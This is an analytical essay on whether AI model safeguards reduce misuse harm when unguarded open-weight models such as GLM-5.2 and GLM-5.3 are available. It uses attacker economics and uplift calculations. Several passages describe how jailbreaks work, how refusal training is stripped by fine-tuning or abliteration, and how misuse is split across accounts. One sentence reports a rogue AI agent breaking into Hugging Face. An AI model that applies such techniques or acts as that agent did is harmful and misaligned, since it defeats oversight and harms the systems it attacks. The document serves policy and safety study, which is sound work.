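# Is model-level AI safety worth much if defenders must assume every attacker has an unguarded model?

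## Safeguards, open weights and the kinds of attacker

Model-level safety means the measures a developer applies to an AI model, or to the service that runs it, to keep the model from helping anyone do harm. Each measure is a safeguard. A familiar example is a chatbot's refusal to write ransomware, but safeguards can also include filters on inputs and outputs, staff who close abusive accounts, and checks on customers' identities. Outside defences are protections separate from the model, such as software patches that close the hole before the ransomware arrives, email filters, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and vaccines. Whether they work does not depend on which model the attacker used.

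People who run defences outside AI models are often told to plan as if every attacker had an unguarded model, meaning one whose safeguards are absent, removed or trivial to bypass. If they are right to plan this way, what do the safeguards on other models still achieve, and would a laboratory do better to spend the same money and staff on outside defences? The question is mainly about deliberate misuse, where someone turns to a model for help with breaking into a network, running a fraud or culturing a pathogen. It is secondarily about harms that need no ill-intentioned user, as when a model gives dangerous advice to a person in distress, or when an agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) does damage that nobody asked for.

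### Weights and who holds them

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce text, a program converts the user's words into numbers, puts them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values, feeds in an enormous amount of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the true continuation more probable. This long first phase produces a base model. A shorter second phase, post-training, turns the base model into a usable assistant by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour. Post-training can also add a good deal of ability. The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, writes on its download page for *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the model has the same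 base as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from post-training.

Anyone who has the file of a model's weights can run the model. With a closed model, only the developer and perhaps a few cloud companies under contract have the file. Everyone else sends requests to a service, where the developer can monitor use and ban accounts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, acknowledges intermediate arrangements but puts the important boundary at public download. Until then, the developer can update a filter, cut off a customer or shut the model down, but nobody can recall copies once the public has downloaded them.

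Running a large model privately takes more than a laptop. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, which take up roughly 750 gigabytes at one byte each. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights from a public sharing site and ran them on data-centre chips in the cloud. Other companies host open-weight models and sell access, so a user can also use one without downloading it.

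### How the safeguards work

Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer collects requests the model should decline and similar-looking requests it should answer, then either writes example answers or has people or another model grade the model's attempts. Further training makes the model likely to refuse the first group. The knowledge stays in the weights, but the model becomes less likely to reveal it. Because refusal depends on how a request looks, rewording the request can sometimes get around it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards were meant to refuse, such as a request framed as fiction, a false claim of authority, or an encoded question.

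Training-data filtering happens before training begins. The developer uses keyword lists or a small classifier to remove documents on a chosen dangerous subject, such as methods for making a virus spread more easily. A model that was not trained on the material cannot recite it, however clever the prompt, though it may still infer some of it from related knowledge. Filtering works better for narrow bodies of fact than for general skills. Finding a flaw in a program to attack it takes much the same ability as finding the flaw to fix it, so a developer who wants a good programming model can hardly leave that ability out.

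Classifiers are separate models, usually smaller, that check requests and answers. An input classifier scores a request before the main model answers. An output classifier scores the answer as it is written and can cut it off partway. The developer chooses the score at which blocking starts, and a stricter setting blocks more attackers but also more people doing legitimate work. Defenders are sometimes among the people blocked. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported in August 2026 that Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models, had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a break-in by a rogue OpenAI agent. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it did so after guardrails had stopped leading US models from helping.

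A service finds accounts to ban by keeping logs, which automated tools and staff search for patterns that a single request would not reveal, such as one customer asking for forty innocuous fragments of the same malicious program. The service then closes the account. The customer may come back with a new email address and payment card. Identity checks make this harder because the service asks for an official document, a company registration or proof of a professional role before it grants access, and a false identity is harder to obtain than a new email address.

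Identity checks also let a developer loosen other safeguards for people it trusts. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, in which its classifiers block less, in an October 2026 addition to *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

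Developers combine these measures because none has proved sufficient alone. Zhang repeats the usual comparison to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which a threat that passes through a hole in one slice meets the next. He also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts protective measures into four layers: training, deployment, post-deployment monitoring and societal resilience. The first three are roughly model-level safety, and the fourth is roughly outside defences.

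### What survives a download

CAISI uses "model-level" only for safeguards inside the model itself and calls others, such as classifiers, "system-level". This report uses "model-level" for both, but what happens to a safeguard once the weights are public depends on which kind it is.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Comes with the file, but the new holder can remove it |
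| Training-data filtering | In the weights, as a gap in knowledge | The gap remains until the new holder fills it |
| Input and output classifiers | In the service | Absent, unless whoever runs the model installs some |
| Account bans | In the service | No effect on a private copy; a hosting company can still ban its own customers |
| Identity checks | In the service | No effect on a private copy; a hosting company can impose its own |

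The two common ways to remove refusal training are fine-tuning and abliteration. In fine-tuning, the operator briefly trains the model further on examples in which it complies with requests it used to decline. In abliteration, which CAISI mentions by name, the operator runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, compares the internal activity, isolates the pattern that accompanies refusal, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. Neither method requires the developer's permission, and the developer cannot see it happen.

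To fill a gap left by data filtering, someone who has obtained the model has to find the missing material and then train the model on it or paste it into the prompt. That takes some knowledge of what is missing.

### Four kinds of attacker

How much this matters depends on who is attacking. Zhang complains that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes that they describe each attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. A coarser division by skill, money and patience gives four kinds of attacker.

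Curious novices have little of any of the three. They include a teenager who wants to see whether a school's network will crash and an angry person who types a question about poisons. They use whatever tool is at hand and may lose interest within an hour.

Ordinary criminals want money and treat crime as work. They have some skill, often more in deception than in programming, and they buy or copy what they cannot make. They spend only what they expect the next job to earn back, and they move on when another target looks easier. Their attacks are small in scale, but Anthropic points out that attacks on single hospitals or schools can expose sensitive data and put lives at risk.

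Organised groups can divide the work. A ransomware gang may have one member who writes the malware, another who buys stolen passwords and a third who negotiates with victims. It can also spend months on one company. Some groups have aims other than profit. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had its own laboratories and trained chemists.

States have salaried specialists, their own computers and plans that run for years. If a model refuses to help, they can alter an open-weight one, hire people who do not need a model's help, train their own model or try to steal someone else's. The kinds of attacker are not sharply separate, since governments sometimes hire or shelter criminal groups, and a novice can become a criminal in a few months.

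A safeguard usually adds friction rather than making an attack impossible. The attacker needs more time, money or skill, or faces a higher risk of detection. A marginal actor is a would-be attacker whom a modest amount of friction would deter or cause to fail. Others move to another tool, method or target when one is blocked, which is called displacement. The same person can respond either way on different days. A fraudster who gives up on one chatbot and opens another has been displaced, but the first safeguard has still had an effect if the second tool is worse or leaves a trail that leads to an arrest.

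Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that a model provides over the next best tool, which might be a search engine, a hired expert or another model. For example, if a criminal would succeed in 10 attempts out of 100 with the next best tool and in 15 with the model, the uplift would be five percentage points. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the world beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Both depend on the alternatives, so they change when the alternatives improve. Zhang warns that people who estimate marginal risk often find it hard to agree on the baseline.

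### The releases of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. A same-day AWS notice, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), confirms that access was restricted on Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic wrote that it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could release models of this class widely. It also expected the same abilities to spread. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described the limited release as a head start for selected defenders before malicious actors had comparable models.

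Z.ai released GLM-5.2 publicly on June 16, according to both CAISI and the company's list of releases, *New Released*. LatestLY, an Indian news site, reported that paying subscribers had had access since June 13. The public version came under the MIT licence, which lets users do almost anything with what they download. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

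On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Its release list dates the model August 18. Baptista and Chen report that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, training to reject malicious tasks, and a "trusted access" programme that kept the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told them that as far as he knew no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also defended the principle of open release, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. That argument depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed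 compared with how much a defender must spend to stop them.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 for download on the evening of August 28. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported the release and the terms of its new licence the next day in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Users may run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it and sell products built on it. Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must go through a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service. Z.ai had already conceded, in the August 14 post that Axios reported, that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

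Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. GLM-5.3 became available for download 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced, but this gap measures the lag only to the extent that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview.

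## The argument for planning as if models had no safeguards

Now that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are on public download sites, anyone who can rent the chips can run a strong model and remove its refusals. Some people conclude that work on safeguards is largely wasted. Written out in full, their reasoning has five steps:

1. Some attackers have unguarded models.
2. A defender usually cannot tell which attackers have them.
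3. A defence must hold against the strongest attacker it could plausibly meet.
4. So the safeguards on other models change nothing that a defender does.
5. So those safeguards are worth little.

Few people write out the whole argument like this. People usually state the beginning and the end and leave the listener to fill in the middle, which is easy because the middle is close to what security engineers have taught for more than a century.

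### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and "assume breach"

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Armies were sending many more messages because of the telegraph, and they needed ciphers that soldiers could use in the field without large secret codebooks, which an enemy might capture. The second rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not need secrecy and its theft should do no harm (quoted and translated in Bellovin and Bush, 2002, *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*). Only the key, a short setting shared by the sender and receiver, has to stay secret. An army can change its keys overnight, but if its security depends on keeping a machine's design secret, it has to replace every machine once one is stolen.

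Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who wrote *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), put the rule more briefly in what became known as Shannon's maxim: "the enemy knows the system". Steven Bellovin says a former official of the US National Security Agency (NSA) put it more bluntly, telling him that people there assumed serial number 1 of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

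Network engineers have a similar rule, "assume breach". It belongs to an approach called zero trust, in which a network does not trust a user or device merely because it is already inside. The US government's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* lists the rule as an operating principle alongside "never trust, always verify". The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* start from the assumption that a breach is inevitable or has probably already happened. The network therefore checks every request, gives each user as little access as the job allows, and watches for odd behaviour, so that a thief with one stolen password can reach only one set of files.

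Assuming that the attacker has an unguarded model fits naturally into this tradition, but the tradition gives less support than it seems to for the conclusion that model safeguards are worth little. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's security should depend only on keeping the key secret. Governments that accept the principle still often keep the designs of the ciphers they use for classified information secret, because an enemy who lacks the design has more work to do. Similarly, a company that assumes its network has been breached still requires passwords.

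A better argument against safeguards in the same literature is that an unreliable protection can make people careless. Bellovin and Bush warn that hiding a flaw makes people less likely to fix it. If hospitals put off patching because they had heard that chatbots refuse to write ransomware, the refusals could do more harm than good. This risk is a good reason to tell hospitals to ignore the refusals, but a poor one for removing them.

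### A request without its context

The best-known AI version of the argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in March 2024. They claim that even a model with unbreakable safeguards would help with a great deal of misuse, because it lacks information about how its answers will be used. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone having an unguarded model.

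Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the reader should open the attached file, as thousands of honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment or the linked page, and the attacker has no reason to show either to the model. A developer would have to stop the model from writing any emails to ensure that it never wrote a phishing email.

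Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty in biology and in propaganda. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, keep cells alive in a laboratory, avoid infection and spread the result. Most of the questions this raises are ordinary biology questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. This may work better than lying. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading social media posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones.

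They conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly where the attacker uses the model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also want people who probe models for weaknesses before release to concentrate on giving outside defenders early warning of new kinds of attack. For open-weight models, they cite a framework they helped write, which found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws and a substantial one from sexual images made without the subject's consent. The judgement about software flaws came two years before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding such flaws.

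People who cite the essay's title sometimes leave out its authors' concessions. The authors say explicitly that they do not consider aligning models useless. They make exceptions for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also made an exception for sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured agreed. Even so, they think a developer can reasonably have a model refuse all nudity, since society loses much less from that than from a model that refuses all emails.

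That last concession means that a model's lack of context does not settle whether it should refuse. A developer has to compare the misuse that a refusal prevents with the legitimate use that it blocks. Narayanan and Kapoor make this comparison for nudity and email. For biology they use a stricter test, writing that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering to be *sure* of not helping a bioterrorist. A developer who aimed only to make the terrorist's work slower and less reliable could have the model refuse much less.

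Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought they had made several important points and some mistaken ones. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to act on the model and sometimes on the system around it or the setting in which people use it. He says that choosing between them takes skill, and he finds blanket statements that rule out either one unhelpful. This modest claim is enough to answer the title he was replying to. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, have since divided the available restrictions along similar lines, into restrictions on training data, on the weights and on the running service. They are more ambitious than O'Keefe, since they want hard limits that hold even when someone deliberately tries to draw a forbidden ability out of the model.

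The phishing example is a strong objection to refusals, because a refusal depends on judging one request by its wording. It is a weaker objection to filtering training data, which involves no such judgement. A filtered model lacks the same knowledge whether the user is a terrorist or a vaccine researcher, so the developer has to decide whether hindering the terrorist is worth hindering the researcher.

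A service can also have context that a single request lacks, because it keeps logs and may check identities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider it far easier to review an account after the fact than to build safety into a model, because an analyst has hundreds of requests to go on and can sometimes match them to an attack that has already happened. They add that the risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may deter some attackers. This monitoring does not change the model, but it is still one of the developer's safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor had little reliable evidence in 2024 of how well it worked, because developers disclosed so little.

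Agents complicate the phishing example further, because an attacker can hide the purpose of one email more easily than the purpose of a whole attack. Telling an agent to break into a company, copy the customer records and erase the traces reveals most of the crime. The attacker can still claim to be running an authorised security test, or divide the job among several accounts, but both take effort and leave more evidence for an analyst to find.

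### Attackers who avoid being watched

Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that "restriction is a losing battle". He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams at the developers will monitor and block them. They can instead use open-weight models, which he judged on July 1 to be only a few months behind. An attacker can strip out an open model's safety training and train it further for attack, and the result may be more useful than a closed model. Saxe adds that skilled teams could already break into any organisation they chose by traditional means, as anyone who has paid for a test break-in knows. He also thinks that stopping the spread of these abilities would take more cooperation between the United States and China than the two have managed on other matters.

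He would therefore make the best closed models widely available for security work, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He also wants American laboratories to release stronger open-weight models. He admits that this would help some attackers, but he worries more about Chinese models running commands on everyone's servers. Much of his case depends on defenders gaining more than attackers from tools both can use, which is a separate dispute.

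Saxe had published a rather different-sounding essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the week after GLM-5.2 came out. Saxe writes that until then, an attacker who wanted to use a leading model for hacking had to keep opening fake accounts as the developer closed the old ones, and had to coax the model into helping. Even if this worked, the service kept a log, and anyone who later discovered the attack could use it to learn the attacker's methods, aims and targets. Saxe thinks these obstacles probably helped limit attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months.

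In his view, GLM-5.2 ended the dilemma. Attackers could run it privately on eight data-centre chips, and he thought training it to agree to every request should be trivial. He expected a black market in access to such models, much as criminals already sell malware and stolen passwords.

Read together, the essays do not support the claim that safeguards are worthless. If serious attackers avoid the best model because its developer is monitoring it, as the July essay describes, then monitoring has pushed them to a worse tool. According to the June essay, this effect was large enough to matter until an open-weight model came close to the closed ones in capability. Saxe wants to keep the monitoring but objects to limits on who may use the strongest closed models.

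He gives no count of the attackers who held back, so his claim is a practitioner's impression. He is calmer in July, when he writes that there has been no sudden jump in attacks. But only about two weeks had passed since GLM-5.2's public release, too little time to tell whether the emergency he had announced was real.

### Checking the steps

Some attackers have unguarded models, but to show that safeguards are worth little, one would need to know that nearly everyone they would stop has an unguarded model about as good as the guarded one, or can easily get one. Organised groups and states probably meet that condition whenever the lag is short. A teenager using a free chatbot may not know that open-weight models exist, although a company that hosts one cheaply could make it easy to find and use.

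Defenders also can rarely tell which model an attacker used, for example to write a phishing email. The company running the model may know much more, and it can warn others. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a report by Microsoft and OpenAI on hacking groups that the companies had caught using language models. Defenders lose this source of warning when attackers switch to private copies.

The rule about the strongest plausible attacker is harder to apply than it looks. It suits ciphers because one good cipher protects everybody, with almost no extra work per message. A hospital has to pay for each additional protection with money that it could spend on nurses. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Cormac Herley examines what happens when people apply the rule to everyone. He begins with the textbook attacker, Mallory, who tries one attack after another on a defender called Alice until something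 works. Alice must therefore block every attack. Blocking nine out of ten leaves her no better off than blocking none, so the marginal benefit of almost any single measure is zero.

This is the same inference that people now draw about AI safeguards, and Herley rejects it with arithmetic. He assumes two billion internet users and a generous two million attackers. That makes a thousand users per attacker, so most users cannot have a Mallory of their own. These users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm. Herley accepts the textbook picture for some targets, such as systems that need very high assurance, but complains that people seldom say where it stops applying.

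Even defenders who plan for the worst make some decisions based on how many attacks they expect and how soon. A bank has to decide how many fraud analysts to employ. A software company with 400 known flaws has to decide which to fix first. The head start that selected defenders got from Mythos Preview was useful only because they did something different with the time. So safeguards change some of what defenders do, though they may not change which protections they eventually need.

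The last step would fail even if all the others held. Planning for the strongest attacker is a rule for designing a defence, and it doesn't involve estimating how many attackers there are or how often they will try. Engineers install sprinklers on the assumption that a fire has already started, but safe wiring is still worth the money. The design of a defence depends on the ability of the strongest attacker, whereas the harm to society is the total caused by all attackers. A safeguard can therefore reduce the total harm even if it doesn't weaken the strongest attacker.

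Suppose 1,000 people attempt a fraud by email and a filter stops 95% of the attempts, so 50 succeed. If safeguards on popular models cause 300 of those people to give up, 35 succeed, even though the filter and the strongest attacker are the same. The number of attempts matters unless the filter is perfect.

The number of attempts still matters even when society must prevent every attack from succeeding. If ten groups each have a 1% chance of starting an epidemic, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6%. With five groups, it is about 4.9%.

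### Why possible attacks often do not happen

All this assumes that some attackers give up when an attack becomes more expensive. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from evidence that open weaknesses often go unexploited, contrary to the obvious objection that someone will eventually exploit them even if other attackers give up. One survey the paper cites found that 90% of users had the same password on several accounts, and that 20% had used a pet's name or an important date as a password. Yet estimates of the share of users who lost control of an account in a year were below 5%.

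Their explanation is that most attackers are trying to make money from a large crowd and cannot tell in advance who in the crowd is worth attacking. They write the attacker's expected profit from a given kind of attack in a form that simplifies to:

**profit = (1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) − *C***

Here *s* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, *p*₁ is the chance that the first user falls for the attack, *G*₁ is what the attacker would gain from that user, and so on for all *n* users. *C* is the cost of attacking the whole crowd. The attack makes sense only if the result is positive. Even if some users are very easy to rob, the attacker loses money overall when there are too few of them or when finding them costs too much. Nobody then carries out the attack, so other people's caution protects the careless users too.

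Florêncio and Herley consider someone who uses their dog's name as the password for a bank account containing $100. Suppose that 1% of users do this, and that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. Only one user in a million then meets all three conditions. If 100 attackers try this, they all break into the same account and have to share the money. Each attacker's expected return is about a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked, a hundred-millionth of the $100 it first appeared to be.

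These numbers predate language models, and cheap models change some of them. Herley classed carefully researched phishing as an attack that does not scale, because someone had to study each victim. By 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had found in small tests that a model could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to an individual. A model that can research many victims quickly lowers *C*, and one that writes convincingly raises the *p*'s. Models help less with the other obstacles, since rival attackers still compete for the same accounts and banks still reverse suspicious transfers. To get money out, a thief often needs a "money mule", a person who receives the stolen funds and sends them on by a method the bank cannot undo. Herley reports that the shortage of mules was what limited bank password theft, because each mule could be used for only one or two transfers.

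If cost is the main thing that holds attackers back, as Herley argues, then a safeguard that restores some of that cost is useful. A rise in *C* may turn a small profit into a loss, though it will barely affect an attacker who was already making a large one. A safeguard can still fail, because an attacker refused by one model may have an equally easy alternative in another. Florêncio and Herley describe a similar case, in which researchers had found a clever attack on the chip-and-PIN system used by European bank cards. Criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards that needed no PIN.

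Their paper also strongly supports outside defences. A bank that gets better at spotting fraud raises *s* for all its customers, including the careless ones, and the authors suggest that this may be a bank's best investment. The benefit is the same whichever model an attacker used.

Florêncio and Herley state that their calculation covers only attackers who want money and do not know their victims. It leaves out people motivated by revenge, curiosity or the wish for fame, as well as patient, well-funded intruders who have chosen one target. It would have been of little use for understanding Aum Shinrikyo. For a government ministry or a laboratory that holds dangerous viruses, the textbook Mallory is a reasonable model of the threat, and planning for the strongest attacker is the right policy.

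### One defender and everyone else

A hospital's head of security is therefore right to ignore the safeguards on AI models. The hospital needs the same backups and email filters whether or not most chatbots refuse to write ransomware, because one attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.3 can shut its wards. A regulator responsible for 2,000 hospitals should give each the same advice, but would also care whether criminals attacked 40 or 60 of them in a year, and safeguards might affect that number.

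The benefit of safeguards is hard for any one hospital to see, because it can't tell an attack that a safeguard prevented from one that nobody planned. A developer deciding whether to pay for a better classifier has to consider everyone its users might attack. It needs to know how many attackers would give up, how many would switch to another model, and how much worse that model would be for the attack.

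## Calculating what a safeguard prevents when an unguarded model exists

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) shows how a developer could turn tests of its safeguards into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause some large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if the novice puts more than two weeks into it.

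The paper centers on an "uplift model" that treats an attack as a job that takes time. AI shortens the job, safeguards lengthen it again, and attackers give up after different amounts of time.

### The uplift model

The developer needs seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| *D* | Average damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
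| *f*(*t*) | How attempts are spread over different amounts of time invested | Expert judgement |
| *N*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI | Expert judgement |
| *U*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the unguarded version of the model | Expert judgement, informed by tests of what the model can do |
| *Q* | Harmful requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded version | The same |
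| *E*(*r*) | Extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Tests of the safeguards |

The expected damage per year is then:

**risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t***

Here *p*(*t*) is whichever success curve applies. The integral gives the average chance of success, weighting the chance for each amount of time by the share of attempts that last that long. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and a success does $10 million of damage. Half the attackers stop after three weeks, when their chance of success is 1%, and half after ten weeks, when it is 9%. The average chance is 5%, so the developer should expect one success and $10 million of damage a year.

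To find *E*(*r*), the developer hires a red team, meaning people paid to defeat the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, in any order and with any wording, and the developer records how many requests succeed over time. It scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. Because constant bans would interrupt this work, the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. It bases the penalty on how long a separate team takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

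The safeguards then shift the success curve. If *G*(*t*) is the chance of success with the guarded model, the shift is:

***G*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *U*(*r*/*Q*)**

A novice using the unguarded version needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With the guarded version, the novice reaches the same chance of success *E*(*r*) days later. For example, suppose a novice makes five requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 100 requests. With the unguarded version, the novice reaches that chance on day 20. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice reaches it on day 50, so someone who gives up on day 40 would not reach it.

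The uplift from the guarded model is the risk calculated with *G* minus the risk calculated with *N*. The paper's formula for the no-AI risk contains *U*, apparently by mistake, where its definitions require *N*. Taken literally, the formula would make the uplift of any guarded model zero or negative.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but they think a developer can choose the risk model's inputs so that the errors overstate the risk. Two assumptions are especially relevant here. The first is that the number of attempts is fixed, so the model leaves out anyone whom an identity check discourages from starting. The second is that the assistant affects risk only through time, so a safeguard that might get an attacker arrested counts only if someone expresses the fear of arrest as a number of hours.

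### When the safeguards suddenly fail

The paper also simulates what happens if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. Novices start their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment the safeguards stop working for everyone. In the example run, the risk passes the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appears. It takes that long because attempts are slow, and someone who is halfway through one when the jailbreak appears speeds up but still has the other half to do. The hypothetical developer has promised to fix such problems or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time.

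The three-month figure comes from example settings, and the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak attracts no new attackers. Clymer and colleagues warn that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak made a harm possible within days.

The same simulation roughly shows what happens when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Novices again gain the full ability of an unguarded model at a particular moment, and the risk again climbs to a new plateau over some months. This time no developer can restrict access at the end of the first month.

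### Adding a rival model

The paper compares the developer's assistant with no assistant at all. Other AI models appear only among the tools the red team may use. The comparison therefore leaves out displacement, the effect that people who doubt safeguards point to.

Adding a rival takes one more curve. Let *V*(*t*) be the chance of success with the best unguarded model that someone else has released. An attacker with time *t* to spend picks whichever option gives the best chance, so the harm that safeguards prevent is:

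***a* × *D* × ∫ [max(*U*, *V*, *N*) − max(*G*, *V*, *N*)] *f*(*t*) d*t***

The first maximum is the attacker's best chance without the developer's safeguards, and the second is the best chance with them. When *V* is as high as *U*, the two are equal, so the safeguards prevent nothing.

An invented example shows what happens in between. Suppose 1,000 novices a year consider an attack, and a share e^(−*h*/50) of them are willing to spend at least *h* hours on it, which makes the average 50 hours. For simplicity, assume an attack succeeds as soon as the attacker has put in the necessary hours. An attack takes 200 hours without AI, 50 with an unguarded frontier model (one of the most capable available), 150 with the guarded version of that model, and 100 with an older unguarded model.

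With no safeguards on the frontier model, 1,000 × e^(−50/50), or about 368, of the novices succeed. The number who succeed with safeguards in place depends on the rival:

| Best unguarded rival | Attacker's quickest route if safeguards stay | Successful attacks | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Guarded model, 150 hours | 50 | 318 |
| Older model | Older model, 100 hours | 135 | 233 |
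| Equal model | Equal model, 50 hours | 368 | 0 |

When the older model is available, every attacker switches to it from the guarded one. Each attack then takes 50 hours longer than it would have with the unguarded frontier model, and 233 attackers will not spend the extra time.

The example also shows that strengthening a safeguard eventually stops helping. While the older model is available, raising the time needed with the guarded model from 150 hours to 1,500 would prevent no further attacks, because attackers could use the older model and finish in 100. Even without the older model, going beyond 200 hours would prevent no more attacks, because attackers can do the work in that time without AI. When the older model is available, the laboratory would do better to consider how soon that model will improve. If it caught up after four months, and novices started at a steady rate, the safeguards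 would have prevented about 78 attacks rather than 233. How long such a gap lasts in practice has to be measured.

### Patient attackers

Of 1,000 attackers who will spend an average of 1,000 hours (about half a year of full-time work) before giving up, 951 succeed without safeguards. With safeguards and the older rival available, 905 still succeed. The safeguards prevent about 5% of these attacks, compared with 63% of the novices' attacks. If there were no rival, they would prevent 10% of these attacks and 86% of the novices'.

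With this distribution of patience, the share prevented depends only on how the extra hours compare with the average patience *m*:

**share prevented = 1 − e^(−extra hours / *m*)**

Fifty extra hours equals the average novice's patience but only one-twentieth of a patient attacker's, which is why safeguards are commonly thought to stop amateurs and not professionals. The effect on professionals can still matter. The safeguards prevent 46 attacks by the patient group, and if each of those would have done five times as much damage as a novice's, the damage avoided would be about the same for both groups.

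Patient attackers can also help novices. Tse, Galeev and colleagues, of Concordia AI and Z.ai, point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a professional team can strip an open-weight model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. The novices in the example can therefore use the older model without knowing how to alter it.

### When an equal rival does not cancel the safeguards

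The zero in the example depends on every attacker knowing about the equal rival and using it easily. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), sets out three conditions under which a developer could weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without raising the risk of misuse. Attackers must know about the rival model, switching to it must be easy, and using two such models together must give no extra benefit. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold.

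Each condition affects the result of the example. If 30% of the novices have never heard of the equal rival, those novices still face the 150-hour job, and the safeguards prevent about 95 attacks. If everyone knows about the rival but needs 20 hours to find a copy, rent chips and get it working, the safeguards prevent about 121.

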